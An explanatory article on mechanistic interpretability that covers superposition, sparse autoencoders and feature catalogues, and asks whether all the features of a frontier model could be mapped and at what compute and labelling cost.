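# Can all the features of a frontier AI model be mapped, and what can a partial catalogue do for safety?

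## What is a feature, and what would a complete catalogue of them be?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers it computes along the way. The field exists because developers design only the training process and, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Much of the work since 2022 has tried to break a model's internal activity into *features*, units that each stand for something a person could name, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in computer code. Some safety researchers hoped to go through a full list of a model's features and check that none was dangerous. Whether anyone can make such a list for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable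 models of its day, depends partly on what a feature is and on what "full" means.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read from a running vector, the *residual stream*, and add their results back into it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

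An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A *neuron* is a single hidden unit in an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, analyzed a tiny one-layer model with 512 neurons and a residual stream 128 numbers wide.

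The obvious way to catalogue a model's parts, writing down what makes each neuron fire, works for only some neurons. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to things with no evident connection. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their own small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A label for the second neuron would have to list all four, and seeing it fire would not show which of them was present.

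So researchers look for a different unit, but they have never quite agreed on how to define it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. The second requires that humans understand the property, which would exclude a chemical structure that no chemist has described, even though a protein-folding model may well track it. The third, which they adopted, is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

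Most researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ over all the features present. This is an assumption about how networks store information, and a fair amount of evidence supports it. In older word-vector models, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

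### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

A space with $n$ dimensions fits only $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If features needed such directions, a model could hold no more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that models hold many more by letting the directions overlap. This is plausible because the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles to one another grows exponentially with $n$.

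The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, in a two-dimensional space. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, then applying a ReLU.

| What is present | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
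| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.5 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the readout is perfect, because A's overlap with B and C is negative and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. When A and B are present at equal strength, each is read out at half its strength. If B is only half as strong as A, its readout is zero. When all three are present at equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

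This arrangement would work badly if features were often present together, but most are rare. Suppose each of the three is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide on about 0.03% of tokens, or roughly one in a hundred of those where any is present. The model can therefore represent a third feature with only rare interference.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training alone can produce this trade-off. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the networks kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement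 is the equilateral triangle in the table. The researchers knew what the features were only because they had made them up, and they said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when the features are at right angles to one another but the whole set is rotated out of line with the neurons.

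### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, the activations contain the features, but nobody knows their directions. The standard tool for estimating those directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct each of the model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is called a *latent*, and an autoencoder's full set of latents is its *dictionary*.

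In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an activation $x$ goes first through an encoder, which computes how strongly each latent fires, and then through a decoder, which computes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$W_e$ and $W_d$ are tables of weights, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one latent, with length 1. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, on average over billions of activations:

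$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes all latent activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The triangle can serve as a dictionary of three latents. Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, with $b_e = -0.1$, $b_d = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and the activation is (0.9, 0.1). The first latent is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other two are negative before the ReLU, which sets them to zero. The decoder returns 0.8 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0). The error of (0.1, 0.1) adds 0.02 to the loss and the sparsity term adds 0.08, for a total of 0.100.

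This dictionary could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with the first latent at 0.96 and the second at 0.12, but that would have given a worse loss of 0.107. So even an autoencoder that minimises its loss will leave out some of the activity, and the loss doesn't distinguish activity that matters to the model's behaviour from activity that doesn't.

A stronger decoder could do better on the muddled rows of the table. A search for the smallest set of features that fits (0.75, 0.43) would correctly return A at 1 and B at 0.5. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker autoencoder partly because they worried that a strong search would recover features the model itself cannot read. An autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should have similar abilities.

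They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer. Some latents stopped firing during training, and the team periodically reset these *dead* latents so that they might start firing again. Latents that fire on some of the data are *alive*. In June 2026, contributors to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called this method, the sparse autoencoder, a valuable tool.

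### A latent is an estimate of a feature

A latent is part of the autoencoder and may or may not match a feature, which is part of the model. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. Anthropic was counting latents when it announced in May 2024 that it had extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models.

The Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues shows how good the match can be, and where it frays. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. Where the latent fires strongly the share is 98%, and where it barely fires, 25%. Deleting its contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron did the same job; the closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Yet the latent stayed silent on several examples of the prefix "al-",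 the Arabic for "the", and in exactly those places another Arabic latent fired instead. Does the model have one Arabic feature that the dictionary has cut in two, or two features? The autoencoder cannot settle that, and Shi and colleagues list such splitting among the method's documented failures. (Whether there is a fact of the matter at all is a further dispute.)

A dictionary is a table of numbers. Adding descriptions of what its entries respond to makes it a *feature catalogue*. People can write the descriptions for a few hundred latents, but for thousands or millions a language model has to do it. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, examples of tokens on which a latent fired, at strengths from weak to strong, and had it write an explanation. They then had the model use only the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would fire on new text, and measured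 how well the predictions matched the actual activations. The predictions were significantly more accurate for latents than for neurons. In a second test, the model used the explanation to judge which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the researchers also scored latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

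These scores measure whether a description fits a feature. They are weaker evidence of whether the network uses the feature because, as Shi and colleagues note, a feature that people can describe well may play no part in what the network does. The *depth* of a catalogue is how fully someone understands a given feature in it, including the feature's causes and effects. Its *coverage* is the share of the model's features that it contains.

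Three other tools come up constantly alongside dictionaries:

- A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance, such as whether a statement is false. It needs labelled examples and no catalogue. It can also mislead: Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives the case of a probe that finds a "dog head detector" in a layer which so far has only snouts, fur and eyes, because together those predict a dog head very well.
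- *Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. When Anthropic turned up a Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.
- A *circuit* is a set of features or neurons, together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. A very small one computes an absolute value with two neurons: one fires for positive inputs, the other for negative inputs, and the next layer adds them.

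### The hope of listing everything

The safety argument for a catalogue goes back to a section near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Testing the model's outputs cannot establish this, because there are always inputs that nobody has tried. But if researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features", they could make claims about every feature in the model, which would be a large step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. A catalogue might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. Superposition makes the features hard to list. Without it, each feature would have its own neuron, so a list of the neurons would also be a list of the features.

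Elhage and colleagues thought it might be possible to claim that none of a model's deception features takes part in certain specified circuits. They were not quite proposing the simpler check of searching the list for a "deceptive behaviour" feature and finding none. As they remarked in a footnote, a model that represents the world will represent unsavoury behaviour too. For example, it needs some notion of deception to read a spy novel.

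Olah, a co-author of that paper, repeated the idea in May 2023 as a "north star" for his team at Anthropic. A complete set of features would provide a "hook to enumerate over" for claims like "a model will never lie". He also called the idea vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. That October, *Towards Monosemanticity* gave Anthropic's first detailed demonstration that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable units from a language model. The researchers had by then given up on training models without superposition, because they had found that neurons could stay polysemantic even in such models.

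This plan is now called *enumerative safety*. A standard objection, described in the online teaching text *Critiques of Interpretability*, is that risk often comes from high-level behaviours, which a search for individual risky components can miss. This is a strong objection to the simple version of the plan. It is a weaker objection to the version about circuits, which already covers how features combine, but that version requires much more than a list of features.

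### Three things "complete" could mean

Bricken and colleagues said the question they were least able to answer was how complete their dictionary was, and they noticed that this was actually several questions.

**Every concept has an entry.** This is full coverage, as the word "catalogue" suggests. It presupposes that the model has a definite set of features, and measuring it requires knowing how many there are. Rare features make this count difficult. Elhage and colleagues observed that language models know of people with quite modest public presences, including themselves, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens. Even in the one-layer model, each larger dictionary revealed rarer latents, which Bricken and colleagues took as a sign that they had not found all the features.

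**The dictionary rebuilds all the activity.** This criterion can be measured without knowing the true features. Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 latents, preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, and one with 131,072 preserved 94.5%. They advised considerable caution about these figures because they expected each further percentage point to take more features than the last. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because a dictionary with one latent for each of the 512 neurons could rebuild the layer exactly and be as hard to read as the neurons.

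**Every behaviour can be explained from the entries.** This standard requires the catalogue to show which features cause which, and through what circuits they affect the output. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network in roughly this way, as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A direct test would replace the real activations with those predicted from the written descriptions and check whether the model still behaves the same. Bricken and colleagues estimated that a naive version of this test for 100,000 latents would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 rates, and did not run it.

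A dictionary can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Even a latent for every concept explains little about behaviour if nobody has traced the circuits, and a reconstruction that is 99% accurate may still lack the one rare feature on which some dangerous behaviour depends. To meet the hopes for safety, a dictionary must be complete in the third sense, at least for the dangerous behaviours. That requires completeness in the first sense too, because no explanation can use a missing entry. The explanations must also hold for inputs unlike any the researchers have collected, as Elhage and colleagues insisted. An autoencoder learns only from the activations it gets in training, so it cannot learn a feature that never fires in that sample.

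## How many features might a frontier model have, and what would it cost to find them all?

Nobody has counted the features of a frontier model. The closest thing to a count is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model of early 2024. The team trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and then looked for concepts that the dictionaries lacked. All three covered the residual stream halfway through the model. The team chose this location because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layers, so training takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract features there. Sonnet is long out of date, but the relation they found between a dictionary's size and the concepts in it gives a way to estimate the cost of a fuller catalogue.

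### Looking for the London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues had no list of Sonnet's true features, so they checked the dictionaries against concepts that Sonnet had evidently learned. They gave it a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any of the five descriptions gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing. The test was fairly strict, since a description that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, while one that said "especially" Feynman would just pass.

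When asked, Sonnet could list every London borough, and for many areas it could name tens of streets. Yet in their largest dictionary, the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test can miss a latent that ranks sixth or lower in strength or has a poor description, so the true share may be somewhat higher. But coverage rose with dictionary size, as one would expect if the smaller dictionaries really lacked entries. The dictionaries with 4 million and 34 million latents also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

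A concept seems more likely to get a latent the more often it appears in the training data. Chemical elements that come up often almost always had a latent, and obscure ones did not. The team then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), choosing concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching the text for the word. This is a crude measure, since a search for the element lead also finds the verb "lead", but the pattern was similar in all four categories.

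### One over the number of alive latents

In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. This number excludes latents that never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the larger dictionaries had many of those.

| Latents trained | Share dead | Alive latents | One over the alive latents |
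|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the results from all three dictionaries fell roughly on one S-shaped curve. The threshold is therefore gradual, and some concepts on either side of it are exceptions.

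Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, the observation that the *n*th most common item in many collections is about 1/*n* times as frequent as the most common one. Suppose that features follow this law, that the most common one appears on nearly every token, and that a dictionary learns features in order of frequency. Then a dictionary with *N* alive latents would cover the *N* most common features, the rarest of which appears on about 1/*N* of tokens.

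There are two reasons to be careful about extending the rule. It is based on concrete nouns, but a safety researcher is more likely to be interested in a concept like "the user is being misled", which has no single word to search for. It's also unclear whether the threshold depends on how often a concept appears in Sonnet's training data or in the autoencoders', because the two were very similar.

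If the autoencoder's data is what matters, training it mostly on text about a chosen subject could find rare concepts in that subject with little compute. A concept that is one in a billion in ordinary text might be one in a million in a library of virology papers. But this works only for subjects that someone has thought of, so it gives up part of the appeal of a full catalogue.

A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, so the boroughs without latents may well be present as combinations. This is reassuring for someone who wants to rebuild the model's activity, but less so for someone searching the list of entries for a particular danger, because there are far more possible combinations than entries.

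### The price of a one-in-a-billion concept

Templeton and colleagues noted that, under this rule, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should require about a billion alive latents. The table below gives a rough cost for a single layer on that basis, using assumed values for the model's width, the number of training tokens and the share of latents that are alive.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
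|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the concept | 1 in 1 billion tokens | Chosen for the example |
| Alive latents | 1 billion | The frequency rule |
| All latents | 2.8 billion | Assumes the alive share of the largest Sonnet dictionary, about 36% |
| Dictionary parameters | 46 trillion | Assumes a residual stream 8,192 wide; each latent has 8,192 encoder weights and 8,192 decoder weights |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | Assumed, so that the concept turns up about 1,000 times |
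| Arithmetic operations | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 6 operations per parameter per token |

The six operations are the usual estimate, per weight per token, for training a network with dense arithmetic, in which every weight is used on every token. Running the network forwards takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Leading developers rarely publish their training compute, so suppose that the frontier model took 10²⁷ operations to train. One layer's dictionary would then take 28% as much compute as the model did. If the model has 100 layers and each gets its own dictionary, the total is 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, or 28 times the model's training compute. Even if the model had taken 10²⁸ operations to train, its dictionaries would take nearly three times as many.

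Most of this arithmetic is wasted on latents that don't fire. In the Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. A program can skip the decoder weights of all the others, along with the updates to their encoder weights. It still has to run the encoder forwards for every latent to determine which ones fire. That takes two operations per encoder weight, and the encoder has half of the weights, so the average falls from six operations per parameter to one. The total for 100 layers falls to about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations. If a better training method also kept every latent alive, the total would fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁷, which is still more than the compute assumed for training the model.

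Sparse arithmetic does not reduce memory use. One layer's 46 trillion parameters would take up 92 terabytes at two bytes each, not counting the extra numbers that training stores for each parameter. Storing a trillion activations of width 8,192 would take another 16 petabytes, though a team could avoid this by rerunning the model to regenerate them when needed.

Multiplying by the number of layers probably overstates the cost, since the residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next and a shared dictionary might avoid paying for the same feature many times. On the other hand, one in a billion is not especially rare. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, a concept at that frequency turns up 10,000 times. Something that turned up 1,000 times would be ten times rarer, and by the frequency rule it would need ten times as many latents. Templeton and colleagues also note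 that if an autoencoder must meet each feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. With $N$ features and $T$ training tokens, the compute $C$ then behaves as

$$C \propto N \times T, \qquad T \propto N, \qquad \text{so} \quad C \propto N^2.$$

Finding concepts that are ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as much compute. Under the dense assumptions, the one-layer dictionary would need 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations instead of 2.8 × 10²⁶. Faster chips alone are unlikely to make it feasible to find every feature, because ten times as much compute reaches concepts only about three times rarer.

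Templeton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Sonnet without publishing a calculation. They believed they were far from finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". They had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had reached it, and they were not sure that "all the features" was the right way to frame the problem. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. They called this untenable and said that the field "must find significantly more efficient algorithms". One suggestion was to divide the dictionary into parts and send each token to only a few of them, which would reduce the encoder's compute as well. Another was to use information about which activity affects the model's output, so that an autoencoder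 could learn rare features from fewer examples.

### How many features could a network use?

The cost of finding every feature depends on how many there are. Dictionaries cannot establish that number, because larger ones have so far always turned up more features. Another approach is to work out theoretically how many features a network of a given size can represent.

Storage sets almost no limit, since 8,192 dimensions have room for more nearly perpendicular directions than the number of features anyone might propose. Reading the features back is harder, and the difficulty depends more on how many are active at once than on the total. According to results that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear readout that works for every combination of *k* active features needs a width of nearly *k*². For 300 active features that is around 90,000, about eleven times the width assumed above. Searching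 for the sparsest explanation of an activation needs only a width roughly proportional to *k*, but Bricken and colleagues doubted that a model could use such a powerful method. These widths guarantee recovery for even the worst combination of features, and a model may do well enough with less on the combinations that actually occur.

Computing with features is more demanding than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first limit on it that is less than exponential. In its simplest form the argument only requires counting. Suppose that a layer takes in *m* features and has to output them in some new order, with the weights determining which order. There are *m*! possible orders (*m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1), and each needs a different setting of the weights. If the weights contain *B* bits of information, they have at most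 2^*B* settings, and so

$$2^B \ge m!, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad B \ge \log_2(m!) \approx m \log_2 m.$$

A layer of *n* neurons that takes input from *n* others has *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of features the layer can compute grows no faster than *n*²/log *n*. Adler and Shavit proved the same limit for layers that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features, and extended it to networks that sometimes make mistakes. They also designed a network that computes such ANDs with close to the minimum number of neurons, so the limit can nearly be reached.

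As a rough example, an MLP that reads a residual stream of width 8,192 and has four times that many neurons has about 540 million weights. At 16 bits each, they hold 8.6 billion bits, enough to compute about 300 million features by the argument above. Halfway through a model with 100 such layers, the residual stream could carry the output of 50 of them, or up to about 15 billion features, well above the one billion assumed in the cost estimate.

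Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of the number of features that a network computes. The MLP in the example could compute about one feature for every two of its weights, but a dictionary needs 16,384 weights for each latent. If a real MLP of this size came close to this limit, a dictionary with an entry for everything it computes would be about 9,000 times larger than the MLP itself. The proof does not imply that trained models come close to the limit.

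A network built for one particular task can also compute more features than the limit allows, because the limit applies to a network design that must be able to carry out *any* task in a large family, depending on its weights. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a single layer that takes in *m* features and computes the AND of every possible pair using only about *m*^(2/3) neurons, leaving out logarithmic factors. With a million input features, that would be about 10,000 neurons for 500 billion ANDs. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because computing "every pair" is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to record a choice among many.

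In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the input features and fires if at least two of them are present. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both A and B shows whether both features are present. Other features will set off a few of these neurons, but since few features are present at once, these false activations usually have little effect on the average.

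Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights does this too. So a property can be readable from a network's activations even though nothing in the network uses it. They warn that some of the features people find with sparse autoencoders may be unused in this way. The number of readable properties could therefore be vastly larger than the number that affect the model's behaviour. A safety catalogue needs the properties that affect behaviour, and making the dictionary bigger does not by itself separate them from the rest.

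Errors also build up when a network computes in superposition over many layers. Hänni and colleagues added layers that clean up the noise, and showed that a deep network of width *d* can then imitate logical circuits about *d*^1.5 wide. For a width of 8,192, that is about 740,000 features at each step, again ignoring logarithmic factors. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post on work done at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended the theory from logic gates to whole small networks packed into a large one. How many fit depends on their total number of parameters, not neurons. The post's calculation of how errors spread through several layers was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected it in 2025 by changing the construction, and the main conclusion largely held.

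All of this theory assumes that features are sparse, and most of it also assumes that they are either on or off. Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. With that reservation, we can estimate a range for the number of features in a single layer. At the low end, Templeton and colleagues had about 12 million alive latents for a mid-sized model of 2024, though some of those may be fragments of one another. At the high end, a larger model could have up to something like 15 billion features by the capacity argument. That is about a thousand times as many, and would take about a million times as much compute under the rule that compute grows with the square of the number of features.

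### Latents that never fire

In the largest Sonnet dictionary, around 22 million of the 34 million latents were dead. The alive share also fell as dictionaries grew. Going from 4 million latents to 34 million multiplied the size by eight but the number of alive latents by only a little over four. The cost estimate above assumes the alive share stays at 36%, which may be too high for a dictionary 80 times larger, at least with the training methods of 2024.

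The immediate cause is the ReLU. If a latent's input is negative for every activation in the training data, its output is always zero, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Training therefore doesn't adjust them, and the latent stays dead. Developers have tried restarting dead latents at intervals (as Bricken and colleagues did), giving them an artificial training signal, or adding a loss term that pushes them back into use. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that these remedies add to the cost of training and treat only the symptoms.

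They think the underlying problem is overlap between the directions in the dictionary. When two directions are very similar, a tiny change in an activation can switch the best sparse explanation from one to the other, and a simple one-layer encoder cannot reproduce such jumps. To test this, they made synthetic data from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. When the directions were independent, all the methods worked reasonably well. When the directions had a large component in common, a popular design that keeps only the *k* strongest latents on each token lost more than 95% of its dictionary at typical settings. Their own design, which changes the penalty terms in the loss function, lost about 41%. They also report fewer dead latents on two real language models, the larger of which has 8 billion parameters. These results are promising, but 41% is still a lot,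 and dictionaries with billions of latents would presumably contain many similar directions.

Some of the 22 million latents counted as dead may only have been rare. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A working latent that fires only on a concept found once in 12 million tokens would have about a 43% chance of not firing in that sample. For a concept found once in a billion tokens, the chance is 99%. Real latents usually fire weakly on related text as well, which makes the problem less severe, but a catalogue of very rare features would still need a much longer test to tell rare latents from dead ones.

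### What Google DeepMind paid for Gemma Scope 2

The best public figures on the resources needed to build an actual suite of dictionaries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a set of interpretability tools for the company's open Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters to produce the tools, and believed they were the largest open release of their kind by an AI lab. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. These ten models have about 89 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than eleven times as many parameters as the models. Part of that is duplication, because the release includes several dictionaries of different sizes and sparsity for the same place in a model.

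In its announcement, Google DeepMind promises "full coverage at scale", meaning coverage of every layer of every model in the family, not of every feature. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes dictionaries with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents at three places in every layer. At four layers of each model, the dictionaries for the residual stream go up to about a million latents. If the frequency rule from Sonnet carries over to Gemma, which nobody has shown, even these largest dictionaries would tend to lack entries for concepts that occur less than about once in a million tokens. McDougall and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to measure how much their dictionaries miss, and how much that matters.

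A model can spread a single feature over several layers, so dictionaries trained separately on each layer may give an incomplete picture. One dictionary can cover several layers at once, but if latents at each layer can help to rebuild every later layer, the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. In a naive implementation, so does the amount of arithmetic. Sparse computation made the arithmetic grow roughly linearly, but it didn't reduce the number of weights, so the team split them across many devices.

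To reduce the cost further, they assembled the multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. Joining these produced many latents at different layers for nearly the same concept, so they went through the layers in order and, each time they kept a latent, removed its closest match in the later layers. These duplicates support the suspicion that multiplying the cost of one layer by the number of layers counts many features more than once. Even with these savings, they trained dictionaries spanning all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The dictionaries for the larger models span four layers.

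A much bigger successor may not come from the same team. The post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders.

### Labelling the entries

The cost of describing the entries depends heavily on how carefully researchers check the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues priced a full test but did not run it. At 2023 rates, that test would cost $1.5 million to $3 million for 12 million latents on a single passage.

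McDougall and colleagues used a cheaper method. A language model reads some passages on which a latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and writes an explanation of when it fires. The model then gets a shuffled list of passages and uses the explanation to predict which ones the latent fires on. If we assume that this takes 5,000 tokens per latent and that a suitable model costs $1 per million tokens, labelling 12 million latents would cost $60,000. Labelling a billion latents in one layer would cost $5 million, and doing the same for 100 layers would cost $500 million.

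Rare latents take more preparation because someone has to find text that makes them fire. To collect 20 examples of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a team would have to run about 20 billion tokens through the model and the dictionary. That is far fewer than the trillion tokens used in training, and a single pass can collect examples for all the latents.

Reading the descriptions would also take a long time. Templeton and colleagues expected the number of features and circuits to be a challenge even if every other problem were solved. At five seconds per description, a person working full-time would need about eight years to read 12 million of them and about 700 years to read a billion, so AI models would have to do most of the reading as well as the writing.

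## How much of a model do the largest dictionaries capture?

A dictionary that lacks most of a model's features can still rebuild most of its activity, because common features account for most of that activity. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary with 16 million latents that OpenAI trained on GPT-4 in 2024, when GPT-4 was one of the most capable models. The dictionary scored 98.2% on a common measure, but when GPT-4 ran on the rebuilt activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Both figures are correct, and they differ because of how the two measures work.

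### Variance, loss and a flattering percentage

The simplest measure compares each activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error, divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

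An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the mean activity. Like the autoencoder's own loss, FVU doesn't depend on whether the model uses the activity. Researchers therefore also measure how much the model's prediction loss rises when reconstructions replace the real activations, as Bricken and colleagues did. This loss is usually measured in nats. If the model gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$ nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats.

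Many papers convert the added loss into a percentage called *loss recovered*. The baseline is the loss when someone sets the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{dictionary}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

For a residual stream this baseline is very weak, because setting the whole stream to zero destroys the model's ability to predict text. Suppose the zeroed model does no better than guessing evenly among 100,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 11.5 nats. If the intact model has a loss of 2.0 and replacing the stream with the dictionary's reconstruction raises it to 2.5, the dictionary has recovered about 95% of the loss. A much smaller language model would also score well on this scale, because its loss would be far below 11.5.

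How bad is a rise from 2.0 to 2.5? One way to answer is to ask how little compute would train a model with a loss of 2.5. Loss falls slowly as training compute $C$ grows, towards a floor set by the unpredictability of text. As an example, assume the curve $L = 1.7 + aC^{-0.154}$, which is close to published fits for language models. If $r$ is the model's distance above the floor and $\Delta$ is the added loss, the share of the compute that remains is

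$$\frac{C_{\text{effective}}}{C} = \left(\frac{r}{r + \Delta}\right)^{1/0.154}.$$

| Loss of the intact model | Loss with the dictionary | Effective share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 5.0 | 34% |
| 2.0 | 2.13 | 10% |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.17% |

Adding half a nat of loss is equivalent to removing two thirds of a weak model's training compute, or nearly all of a strong model's. The same added loss is therefore a worse result for a better model. The conversion from loss to compute depends heavily on the assumed curve. With a floor of 1.5 instead of 1.7, the last row would be about 1.1%. OpenAI was in a good position to do the conversion properly because it had a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup.

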